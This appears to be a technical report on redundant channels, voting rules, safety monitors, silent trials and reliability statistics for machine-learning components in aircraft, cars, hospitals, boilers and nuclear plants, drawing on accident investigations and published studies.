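5. In flight, a checking module looks for the current situation in the safety net. If it is there, the system uses the table's instruction. Otherwise it uses the network's.

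The safety net needed less than a megabyte for the team's chosen networks, but the team tested only one combination of aircraft speeds, with both aircraft at the same height. That test used 304,000 boxes, and covering all the speeds would take about 37 million.

Christensen and colleagues built a similar design for two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X. Their networks matched the tables on at least 97% of the data, and the team stored the rest. For the horizontal system, the complete design was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The team checked every point of the table but not the spaces between points, which the Airbus design covers.

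They describe the outputs as 100% correct, meaning that the outputs always agree with the table. This definition is reasonable for certification, where the table is the specification. The design is useful because it removes the errors that compression introduced.

It does not give the aircraft a second channel, though. In any situation, either the network or the stored extract gives the instruction, and nothing compares it with an independent calculation. If the table is wrong, a network that learned it well is wrong too, but passes verification because the two agree. If the network gave a better instruction than the table, verification would record a mismatch and the safety net would replace the instruction with the table's mistaken one.

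Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a decision diagram instead of training a model. The diagram is a branching set of yes-or-no tests that merges identical branches. One table of nearly 90 million situations became a diagram with 483,638 nodes that gives exactly the same instructions. The diagram therefore needs no safety net, but it also reproduces any errors in the table.

### Errors in the table itself

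Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, found such errors in a development version of the table for crewed aircraft, which tells pilots to climb or descend. They used the equations of motion to work out which instructions would keep an aircraft clear of another that flew straight on, then checked 648.6 billion points of the table. With a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, the table gave an instruction that they could not prove safe at 2.3% of the points, although a provably safe one was available.

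In one case, an aircraft was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that was 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. If both had kept their vertical speeds, they would have passed about 1,000 feet apart vertically. Instead, the pilot levelled off in response to the table's advisory not to climb, which brought the aircraft within 67 feet of each other vertically about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced much of the problem to poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began to improve those estimates.

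The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the calculation included many situations that would rarely occur and assumed that the pilot follows the first instruction indefinitely. The real system can correct itself a second later. But a network trained on that version of the table would have learned "do not climb" for the case above, and a safety net based on the table would have approved that instruction.

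Jeannin and colleagues suggest adding their safe regions to the system in flight, so that it replaces an instruction outside them with a safe one where possible. This would work like the safety monitor in a Simplex design, and it could catch errors that the network and the table share. But the monitor would share the table's assumption about how quickly and strongly pilots respond, because its figures come from the work on which ACAS X was based. If real pilots respond more slowly, both the table and the monitor could approve an instruction that comes too late. The proof also holds for other response times, so engineers could repeat the check assuming slower pilots.

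## Deciding what to do when the channels disagree

The monitor that Jeannin and colleagues suggest would overrule the collision-avoidance table when the two disagree. Every system with two channels needs a rule for such cases, because a disagreement shows that at least one channel is wrong but not which one. Depending on the rule, the same two channels can miss a hundredth as many hazards as one channel alone, or twice as many.

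### Either, both or a majority

The boiler's two pressure trips follow an "either" rule, so either one can shut off the gas. Under a "both" rule, the gas would shut off only if both trips called for it. The emergency brakes on the Tesla at Williston followed a "both" rule, engaging only if the camera and the radar agreed. With a third trip, the boiler's owner could use a majority vote, in which any two trips can shut off the gas.

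Suppose each channel misses 1% of hazards and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of safe cases, and the channels fail independently. The either rule misses a hazard only when both channels miss it, which happens for 0.01% of hazards (0.01 × 0.01). But it raises a false alarm whenever either channel does, in about 0.2% of safe cases. The both rule misses every hazard that either channel misses, about 2% of them, but raises a false alarm in only 0.0001% of safe cases.

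The table adds the majority vote and shows what happens if the failures of each pair of channels have a correlation of 0.1:

| Rule | Hazards missed, independent | Hazards missed, r = 0.1 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 1.89% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
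| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.11% to 0.33% | 0.0003% | 0.01% to 0.03% |

Correlation hurts each rule most on the figure an engineer would choose it for. The either rule misses 11 times as many hazards as it would without correlation, and the both rule raises 100 times as many false alarms. Each rule's weaker figure improves slightly, because failures that coincide affect fewer occasions. The figures for the majority vote are ranges because the correlation between pairs does not determine how often all three channels fail together. At a correlation of 1, every rule performs like a single channel.

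The correlation between two channels' misses can differ from the correlation between their false alarms. Fog may hide a pedestrian from both a camera and a laser scanner, while a drifting plastic bag may look like an obstacle only to the scanner.

Even low false-alarm rates can produce many false alarms, because safe cases usually far outnumber hazards. In a million cases that include 100 hazards, two independent channels under the both rule would miss two hazards and raise one false alarm. Under the either rule, they would miss almost none and raise about 2,000 false alarms. The either rule is better if a missed hazard does more than about 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. A missed hazard is plainly that much worse for a boiler, where a false alarm leaves the building cold. This is less obvious for a car, where a false alarm can mean hard braking in front of a lorry.

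Votes suit yes-or-no decisions. When the channels produce numbers, a designer can average them, which reduces small random errors but handles large disagreements badly. If one channel puts an obstacle at 20 metres and the other at 100, the average of 60 is wrong whichever channel is right. Averaging commands can be worse. If one channel steers left around the obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged command sends the vehicle straight into it. With three measurements, the designer can use the middle one, so a single wildly wrong reading has little effect. Switching, as in the Simplex design, avoids mixing commands by giving one channel control at a time.

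### Two frozen sensors against a working one

A majority vote fails if the channels in the majority share a fault. On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The crew were demonstrating the protection that normally prevents a stall, shortly before the aircraft was due to return to its owner, Air New Zealand. That protection relied on three sensors for the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air.

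*Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011) describes the investigation by BEA, where both authors worked. Three days before the flight, maintenance staff had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the sensors. Water inside two of them froze during the cruise, and both stuck at the same angle, though Albright's (2016) case study puts the readings at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees.

The flight computer on a closely related Airbus was programmed to treat two similar values as correct, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*. Under that rule, the computer accepts matching readings from two frozen sensors and rejects the reading from a working one. On flight 888T, the crew reduced thrust at about 4,000 feet and waited for the protection to act, but it never did because the frozen sensors still indicated a normal angle.

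The stall warning did sound close to the wings' actual stall angle, which indicated that the third sensor was working. One sensor was evidently enough to trigger the warning, as under an either rule, but not the protection. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose. But the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up as the aircraft slowed, and a change of control mode then made automatic trim unavailable. The nose rose past 50 degrees and he lost control. The sensors were only part of the cause. David and Sartorius also list the crew's lack of training for such flights and the improvised way they carried out the check.

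The same fault can produce a false alarm instead of a missed hazard. On 5 November 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors stuck while an Airbus A321 was climbing over Spain. Aviation Safety Network reports that the stuck sensors indicated 4.5 degrees when the crew disengaged the autopilot, and that the stall protection acted above 4.2 degrees at that speed. The computer disregarded the third sensor, which was correct, and the protection pushed the nose down. BFU (2015), the German accident investigators, report that the aircraft descended from about 31,000 feet to 27,000 before the crew could stop it.

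To end the unwanted protection and regain normal control, the crew had to switch off one of the sensor-data units that the vote had accepted. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* explains that the computers had already rejected the unit connected to the working sensor, so losing a second one put the aircraft into a mode without the protection.

If all three sensors stick at the same angle, the vote will show no disagreement. After all the sensors on an Airbus A330 became blocked, EASA (2012), the European aviation safety regulator, warned that two or three sensors stuck at the same angle could activate the protection. A later directive, EASA's *Navigation* (2015), deals with replacing the sensors. Better sensors make the shared fault rarer, but they do not make the vote any better at detecting it.

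A program that compared each reading with the aircraft's recent movement, calculated from other instruments, could have rejected the two frozen sensors even though they agreed. A frozen sensor's reading stays constant while the aircraft pitches and changes speed, but a vote can't detect this because it compares readings only at a single moment.

### The emergency brakes that Uber switched off

Engineers sometimes disable a channel in advance because it interferes with the other. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo's emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving.

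The NTSB's report on the crash gives two reasons. The radars of the two systems used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which command took priority if both systems tried to brake.

Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system stopped using her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over.

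Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay worked much like a rule requiring both channels to agree, since the car would not brake hard until a second check or a person had confirmed the hazard. After the delay, the system braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. In Tempe, hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

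The delay probably made less difference than the late recognition. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, braking immediately would have taken only about 8 mph off the car's speed of 43 mph before it reached the woman.

Volvo simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. In the simulations, the emergency brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car slowed enough for her to get clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, compared with 39 mph in the actual crash.

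These results may be too favourable. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The NTSB also says the pedestrian function worked at up to 43 mph, roughly the car's speed, and could reduce that speed by at most 28 mph. That would leave the car travelling at about 15 mph in a collision it could not avoid. Even so, the second channel would probably have prevented the death or at least made it much less likely.

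By December 2018, Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule for the brakes, so Volvo's emergency braking stayed active during automated driving. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before impact. The incompatibility was therefore solvable, but Uber had initially avoided it by disabling Volvo's system.

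### An arbiter can defeat both channels

The Volvo's brake module lacked an arbiter, a component that decides which channel's command the machine carries out. But if every command passes through one arbiter, its failure can make both channels useless. Suppose two channels together miss 0.01% of hazards and the arbiter fails on 0.1% of them. The system then misses about 0.11%, and improving the channels will hardly help.

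The boiler avoids this problem because each trip has its own valve. The valves sit one after the other in the gas pipe, so closing either one stops the gas, which implements the either rule. If the valves were on two parallel branches, both would have to close to stop the gas, which would implement the both rule. A car could combine two braking commands almost as simply, by applying the harder one, but it cannot follow two different steering commands at once.

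*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a car with a main channel for normal driving and a simpler supervisor that can bring the car to safety. The supervisor's arbiter checks the main channel for reported faults, compares the car's planned path with its actual path, and monitors the traffic. Another part of the supervisor stays ready to take over by continuously planning a safe manoeuvre.

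Törngren and colleagues call the supervisor highly critical and want it to have its own reliable sensors. In one version of the design, it sends the main channel a "live signal". If the signal stops, the main channel brings the car to a safe condition. This protects against a supervisor that has crashed, but one that makes bad decisions could keep sending the signal.

The arbiter also has to work out what caused a dangerous situation. If another driver cuts in, the main channel may be working correctly, and a takeover could interrupt its evasive manoeuvre. The supervisor should therefore intervene only if the main channel doesn't begin a safety manoeuvre, or develops a fault during one. Waiting to see whether either happens leaves less time to respond, as Uber's delay did. Törngren and colleagues proposed this design in a position paper and had not tested it.

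They also doubt the supervisor can make up for everything the main channel misses. More cautious perception would catch some of these objects, but its false alarms could create new hazards.

### When stopping is dangerous

The either rule works well for a boiler because shutting off the gas is always safe. Törngren and colleagues point out that simply stopping after a fault may endanger a car in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They want the supervisor to be able to drive to the side of the road as well as make an emergency stop, which makes the supervisor more complicated and so harder to verify.

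A drone that can no longer determine its position has even fewer options. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone in this situation. A learned model searches a camera image for a landing area, avoiding roads and buildings. A monitor checks each candidate at higher resolution and rejects any that contains a forbidden surface. If it rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good landing area is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because the drone may come down on a road instead.

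### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Counting correct and incorrect alarms does not capture these consequences. Guerin and colleagues propose three measures, each averaged over the situations in which the system is meant to work:

- Safety gain is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety the system would have with perfect perception minus its safety with the monitor.
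- Availability cost is the system's performance of its task without the monitor minus its performance with it.

The safety gain plus the residual hazard equals the hazard that the learned model poses on its own. If the only harm is an accident that either happens or does not, the monitor's coverage is the safety gain divided by that total.

In the earlier example of a million cases, a single channel would miss one hazard and raise 1,000 false alarms. Adding a second channel under the either rule reduces accidents from one to 0.01 but causes about 1,000 more unnecessary stops. Under the both rule, the pair misses two hazards instead of one, which causes about one more accident, but nearly all the false alarms disappear.

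Guerin and colleagues tested the drone's monitor on 420 images, most of which they had degraded with effects such as fog and blur. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored its decision on each candidate landing area separately, but only about a third when they compared the places where the drone would have landed. The first method ignored the harm from rejecting good landing areas.

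They found a similar gap with a simulated car. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked vehicles, and a learned detector had to trigger the brakes. The monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. Over 53 runs, most of them with image faults such as smoke or sun glare, the team scored the monitor in two ways:

| What the team scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
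|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the learned model's errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented half the accidents but reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%, whereas the first measure suggests that it removes three quarters of the hazard with little drawback. One early false alarm could cause most of the lost driving time in a run, because the simulated car never set off again after braking. A real car could continue, so it would lose less driving time. The accident figures are also uncertain because there were only about eight accidents in 53 runs (15%), and the monitor prevented four of them.

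Like coverage, these results apply only to the tested model and conditions. Developers also have to choose how to score safety and performance, and the two experiments show that this choice can easily make a monitor look better than it is.

### How people respond to alarms and disagreements

Many systems leave the final decision to a person. In Tempe, Uber relied on the operator to confirm the hazard and brake during the one-second delay, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down until about one second before impact. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

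About 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control three seconds after the system alerted her that it was disengaging. That is only one observation, from a less urgent situation, but if she had needed three seconds again, an alert at the start of the delay would have come too late.

The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On the final trip, the car was moving for about half an hour, and she spent 34% of that time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her behaviour is evidence about inattention during long periods without an alarm, but it cannot show how she would have responded to frequent alarms.

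Most of the evidence on frequent false alarms comes from how designers responded to them. Uber delayed its car's braking because it feared false alarms, and Tesla stopped using radar partly because the radar readings could contradict the cameras. The A321's crew also responded to a disagreement by switching off a channel, although they did so to escape a real danger. These cases do not show how often an operator will ignore a warning after many false ones.

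But even a small tendency to ignore warnings would matter. Under the either rule in the earlier example, about 95% of alarms are false, so an operator has good reason to doubt each one. If a person has to act on each alarm and ignores 5% of the real ones, the pair fails to prevent about 5% of accidents, compared with 1% for a single channel that brakes automatically.

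## What a parallel run can and cannot show

In a parallel run, the learned system receives live inputs but has no authority, so its owner can learn how often it raises false alarms before anyone has to act on them. Hospitals usually call this a silent trial. Car makers call it shadow mode, and *TRIAGE* uses that term for hospitals too. A parallel run is good at exposing frequent faults but gives much weaker evidence about how often both systems will fail on the same rare demand.

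### Running a system without authority

Suppose the boiler's owner wants a neural network to replace the burner controller. A parallel run could go as follows:

1. The engineers freeze the network, so that all the results describe one version, and connect it to the same sensors as the old controller.
2. The old controller keeps running the burner. The network calculates its own setting every second but has no connection to the gas valve.
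3. A recorder stores the sensor readings, both settings and what the pressure did next.
4. The engineers review the occasions when the two settings differed by more than an agreed amount, and work out which was right. They also check a random sample of the occasions when the settings agreed.
5. If the results are good enough, the owner transfers authority in stages. The network might first advise an operator, then run the burner in summer with the old controller ready to take over, and only later run it all year.

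In medicine, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes a similar sequence of six stages for a model that helps doctors choose heart-rhythm drugs. Developers test the model on old records, then on records from other places and periods, and then silently on new patients. A small study of how clinicians use it comes next, followed by a randomised trial and continued surveillance.

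### A silent trial that found a file-format fault

Infants with a swollen kidney sometimes need surgery to clear a blockage. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe a neural network that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need surgery. They scored the network by how often it rated an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, a measure on which guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.90 on images held back from the original collection.

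From August to December 2020, a research team ran the network on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital, while clinicians treated them as usual without seeing the predictions. The score fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the network labelled all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although only 136 were.

The team first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the blockage on the right. Giving the network each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs, and many of the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEG, the score rose to 0.85. A retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys, though it still flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery.

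The held-back images could not expose this fault because they came from the same JPEG collection as the training images. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent trial can also show whether inputs arrive reliably, whether the pattern of missing data changes, and whether delays or the number of alerts make a system impractical. These problems mostly arise in the connection between a model and its surroundings, and they tend to appear within days or weeks.

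Some silent trials measure only predictive performance. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, a model predicted how long children with heart conditions would stay, and the hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* compares these predictions with the actual lengths of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months.

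### Nuclear workshops in place of a live run

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates nuclear safety in Britain, has twice used a "regulatory sandbox" to examine AI. In both, regulators, plant operators and AI specialists met in workshops to test the arguments in mock safety cases. Neither sandbox ran a learned system beside a working plant, so neither measured failure rates.

The first, in 2023, considered a system to help find defects in plant structures, where human inspectors detect about 90% of them. The report, ONR/Environment Agency's *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*, suggests that running the AI in parallel with a fixed model or a different AI system may help people understand its performance, but that failures may still be difficult to identify. The participants wanted the system to start as an adviser that recommends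 places to inspect, and only later become a supervisor whose output alone is enough to skip an inspection. They did not think it possible to quantify the AI component's reliability. Where its failure could do serious harm, the report advises designers to set its probability of failure to 1, so the rest of the system has to be safe without it.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a model from the second sandbox that would sort X-ray images of welds into cleared and defective. A radiographer would review every weld it flags as having a defect that needs action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The developers train and test the model only on images of defects, so their tests cannot show how often it would flag a sound weld. A parallel run in ordinary production would show this quickly, because nearly all the welds are sound. For the same reason, it would take much longer to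 show how many defects the model misses.

Another proposed model would pick out items for sorting radioactive waste. It currently detects about 80% of them, while the manual process puts nothing in the wrong category. A gamma detector would then check the items the model had identified, but this may not help with items the model missed. ONR recommends applying strict controls where the reliability of an AI component is uncertain, and relaxing them only as operating experience shows they are unnecessary.

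### Agreement between two wrong systems

Reviewers spend most of their time on disagreements between the two systems, because checking every moment of a long run would take too many people. If both systems miss a pedestrian, there is no disagreement to review, and the log shows nothing unusual.

A silent trial can hide errors that a model shares with existing practice if that practice also supplies the answers used to score the model. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the infant eventually had surgery. If a surgeon operated unnecessarily and the network had predicted an operation, the prediction counted as correct. Weather forecasters face the same problem when they score a learned model against an analysis that shares its errors.

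Biologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many animals they have not seen. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch carries a mark. Engineers can treat two channels as the two catches. Suppose that over the same drives one channel detects 90 real hazards and the other detects 80, with 75 detected by both. Together they have detected 90 + 80 − 75 = 95 hazards.

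The first channel found 75 of the second channel's 80 hazards, or about 94%. If it finds the same share of all hazards, its 90 detections are about 94% of the total:

total hazards ≈ 90 × 80 / 75 = 96

The estimate is therefore that both channels missed one hazard. But the calculation assumes that the first channel does equally well on the hazards that the second one missed. If their failures have a positive correlation, it does worse on those, so 94% is too high and the estimated total is too low. Every row of this table fits the same log:

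| Hazards missed by both | Hazards in all | Failure correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 105 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 115 | 0.57 |

An engineer cannot determine from the counts of detected hazards which row is true. A correlation of about 0.40, as in the recorded drives with a camera and a LiDAR detector, would mean that both channels missed about ten hazards instead of one. An engineer who expects positive correlation should treat the capture-recapture figure as a minimum.

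To learn more, people have to examine moments when neither channel reported anything. Gottschalk and colleagues mention a method for cars that needs less human labelling, in which a stronger network, or a group of them, labels the recordings and the developer counts its disagreements with the car's own network. The developer can check how closely these disagreements match real errors on a smaller set that people have labelled. This extends human labelling to far more data, but it misses errors common to both networks unless the smaller set contains them.

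### Situations that a silent system never creates

A person driving a car corrects its position many times a minute. Software in shadow mode therefore receives pictures from a car near the middle of its lane, whatever the software would have done. Suppose its commands would move the car one centimetre too far right each second, and each differs too little from the driver's to trigger a review. If the software were driving and never corrected the error, the car would be 30 centimetres off after half a minute, in a position that the parallel run had rarely tested. Fu and colleagues' simulated comparison of three driving systems had the same limitation.

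In hospitals, the main effect missing from a parallel run is the clinician's reaction. Patients don't benefit from a correct warning if nurses ignore it, and they can be harmed if a tired doctor accepts a wrong one. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a way to study how a model behaves, and recommends experiments, especially randomised trials, to learn whether the model improves patients' outcomes.

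However, running a system silently also makes its predictions easier to score. If doctors act on a warning and the patient stays healthy, the warning may have been a false alarm, or the treatment may have worked. The same ambiguity arises on a boiler if the network predicts a pressure rise and turns down the gas, and the pressure then does not rise. Engineers who want clear evidence about the predictions should collect it before they transfer authority to the network.

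### How long a clean run has to be

A boiler that averages one demand a year has about a 37% chance of having none during a twelve-month run. Even if a demand occurs and both channels handle it, the owner has learned very little about whether the probability of failure on demand is as low as 0.001.

If a system has a pfd of p, its chance of passing n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the pfd is below p, engineers need a run so long that a system with a pfd of p would pass it no more than 5% of the time:

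(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ about 3/p

The numbers rise quickly as the claim becomes stronger:

- The weld model's target is to detect 90% of defects, with 95% confidence. It could meet this by finding 29 defects out of 29.
- A boiler trip with a target pfd of 0.001 needs about 3,000 demands, or 3,000 years of service at one demand a year.
- Two trips with a joint target of one in a million need about three million demands.
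- German drivers cause at most about one death per 250 million kilometres, by Gottschalk and colleagues' estimate for 2019. An automated car would have to cover about 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it does at least as well as that.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's probability of failure per demand is below p takes about 3/p demands if none fail, and about 4.7/p if one does. At 99.99% confidence, the number needed with no failures rises to about 9/p. After the system is retrained, earlier demands no longer count directly as evidence of its reliability.

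The demands must also be independent and typical of real use. Kwong and colleagues' 523 kidneys came from only 150 patients, and two scans of the same infant are not independent tests. For cars, Gottschalk and colleagues count at most one camera frame per metre, because frames taken closer together show almost the same scene.

### Proving that two channels are independent

If two channels fail independently, testing them separately takes far fewer demands than testing them as a pair. Testing each channel to a probability of failure on demand of 0.0001 would take about 30,000 demands, or slightly more to keep the overall confidence at 95%. Testing the pair directly to the combined probability of one in a hundred million would take about 300 million demands.

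As the correlation formula implies, this works only if r is about as small as the pfd. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate the data needed to show this by assuming the most favourable case, in which r is exactly 0. A correlation measured over n demands has a random error of about 1/√n. To bring that error low enough, n has to be about

n ≈ 2.7 / p²

with the factor rising from 2.7 to nearly 14 for the strictest confidence level they consider. With p at 0.0001, this is 270 million demands, almost as many as the direct test.

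The pair fails only when both channels fail together, which is rare when their correlation is low. Two independent channels would be expected to fail together only two or three times in 270 million demands. With so few events the formula is only approximate, but no other calculation can get much information about joint failures from a run too short to contain any.

Showing that the second channel catches even 90% of the first one's failures takes about as many demands as testing the resulting joint pfd directly. The same is true of the claim of 99% coverage for a car's monitor.

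### Simulation and hard cases

One reply is to simulate the demands. A simulator can produce as many pedestrians in fog as an engineer wants, and the new system can control the simulated car, so its actions do change the situations it meets. Gottschalk and colleagues consider simulation promising but note that simulators contain a limited number of objects and too little variety in their surroundings. Networks can be trained to make simulated pictures look more realistic, but they cannot add a kind of hazard that nobody thought to model. If the developers of both channels and the simulator forgot about people carrying mattresses, the simulated tests would not reveal failures involving them.

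Engineers can also concentrate their tests on hard cases. Suppose 1% of demands occur in fog, and the pair's target is one joint failure in a million demands. If joint failures happened only in fog, the pair could fail on up to one foggy demand in 10,000 and still meet the target. Showing that the pair stays within this limit takes about 30,000 foggy demands instead of three million ordinary ones.

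Testing only in difficult conditions is enough only if clear weather contributes almost nothing to the failure rate. To show that from tests, the engineers would need the millions of ordinary demands they had hoped to avoid. Gottschalk and colleagues keep supposedly harmless frames in their calculation because fatal crashes with automated driving have begun in situations that people would not have considered critical. They suggest using measures of a network's uncertainty to choose which recordings people should examine first, which is a good way to find faults. But to estimate the failure rate in service from the selected cases, engineers also need to know how often such cases occur and what happens in the rest.

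### Starting from what the assessor already knows

Unlike the 3/p rule, Bayesian methods take into account what the engineers knew before the test. The assessor first writes down how probable each possible pfd seems (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, apply this to a pair in which either channel can act alone. They ask whether it helps to record each channel's failures as well as the joint ones. In their example, long experience has already established that the channels have pfds of 0.001 and 0.0005. The joint pfd therefore lies between 0 and 0.0005, and the assessor starts by treating all values in that range as equally likely. In 10,000 demands, the first channel fails ten times and the second five times, as expected. The table gives the assessor's conclusions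 about the joint pfd, in failures per million demands:

| Evidence | Median, using joint failures only | Median, using all failures | 95% bound, using joint failures only | 95% bound, using all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 250 | 250 | 475 | 475 |
| No joint failures | 70 | 50 | 286 | 180 |
| One joint failure | 155 | 120 | 396 | 271 |
| Five joint failures | 375 | 440 | 480 | 485 |

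The extra records help because they show, each time one channel failed, whether the other failed too. Fifteen separate failures with none in common are more reassuring than knowing only that no joint failures occurred. When all five of the second channel's failures are shared with the first, the extra records correctly make the assessor more pessimistic.

The gain is modest, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge. If the channels were independent, their joint pfd would be 0.5 per million, but even the best result in the table gives a median 100 times higher. Ten thousand demands can rule out a heavy overlap between the channels' failures, but they cannot distinguish independence from a correlation of a few hundredths.

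The estimate also depends heavily on the prior. A second prior with the same average but more weight in the middle of the range gives a median of 188 per million instead of 50 from the same clean result.

Some convenient priors cause stranger problems. With the Dirichlet distribution, which statisticians would normally choose to simplify the calculation, the separate records have no effect on the answer. And if the assessor treats the two pfds as exactly known and neither channel fails, the median rises from 250 to 420. This happens because overlapping failures affect fewer demands, so when the individual rates are fixed, seeing no failures suggests that the failures overlap. In practice, a run of 10,000 demands without a failure should make the assessor doubt the assumed rates instead.

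Bayesian methods are most useful when the prior comes from good evidence. A formal proof of a simple trip's logic can justify a strong prior, as in the calculations based on possible perfection. The evidence before the test is usually much weaker for a neural network that will receive unfamiliar inputs, so confidence in the network has to depend more on the test results.

### When the old system is switched off

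After the network takes over the burner, the owner can keep the old controller running in the background as a benchmark. The ONR and the Environment Agency recommend calibrating an AI system against a benchmark, but only while the benchmark remains valid. If the owner fits a larger burner and updates only the network, the two systems' outputs will differ every day. Staff may learn to ignore the differences, including the few that matter. An engineer who trusts the old controller too much might retrain the network to match the controller's outdated settings.

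Switching the old controller off ends the disagreements without removing the errors that caused them. Later versions of the network can then run alongside only earlier versions, which probably learned from much of the same data. Agreement between versions is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with a controller that engineers designed from equations. ONR/Environment Agency advise operators to assume that existing training data are inadequate whenever an AI system moves to a new phase of operation, which is when an independent comparison would be most useful.

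People can also lose the ability to do the work. Both sandbox reports warn about this, and ONR considers it particularly important where people must make the final decision or take over when the AI is unavailable. When both NATS computers stopped in 2023, staff could still enter flight plans by hand. A boiler owner who wants the old controller as a fallback has to keep testing and updating it, and let the operators run the boiler on it often enough to remember how to use it.

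## How safety standards test whether channels are independent

A parallel run is usually too short to show how often two channels fail together. Safety standards therefore rely mostly on engineering evidence, such as which parts the channels share, how far apart they are and who built them. Each industry checks independence in its own way.

### Layers of protection in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use a controller to run the process and a protection system to stop it in an emergency. IEC 61511, the international standard for protection systems in such plants, lets an owner build the controller to ordinary industrial quality only if the protection system is separate enough that controller faults cannot impair it. The owner must also assess common-cause failures between the two.

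Engineers often estimate the combined effect with a layer-of-protection analysis. They start with the frequency of an upset, a disturbance that would cause an accident if nothing stopped it, and multiply it by the pfd of each protective layer. Suppose a controller overfills a fuel tank about once every ten years. A high-level alarm then prompts an operator to stop the pump, but the alarm or the operator fails one time in ten. If the level keeps rising, a trip closes the inlet valve, and it fails one time in a hundred:

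accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001

The owner can therefore expect one overflow in 10,000 years if the two layers are independent of each other and of whatever caused the upset.

Now suppose a neural network replaces the controller. The table shows the effect of doubling the upset rate, and of sharing a level transmitter when half of all upsets begin with that transmitter reading too low:

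| Change | Accidents per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| The network causes twice as many upsets | 0.0002 |
| The network shares the alarm's transmitter | 0.00055 |
| The network, alarm and trip all share one transmitter | about 0.05 |

In the third row, a low reading makes the network overfill the tank and also silences the alarm, so only the trip remains. Many engineers would be stricter and give the alarm no credit, which raises the estimate to 0.001. In the last row, every low reading leads to an overflow, so the tank overflows about once every 20 years.

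A doubled upset rate is hard to notice. A plant that averages one upset per decade has a 26% chance of two or more in any given decade, so two upsets in that time would not show that the network is worse.

The calculation also assumes that the alarm works equally well for every kind of upset. Suppose the network halves the upset rate by preventing the slow overfills that gave operators plenty of time to respond. If operators miss 40% of the faster ones that remain, the accident rate is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.0002, which is twice what it was before. For the same reason, the monitored car in the study by Terrosi and colleagues crashed more often as its driver improved.

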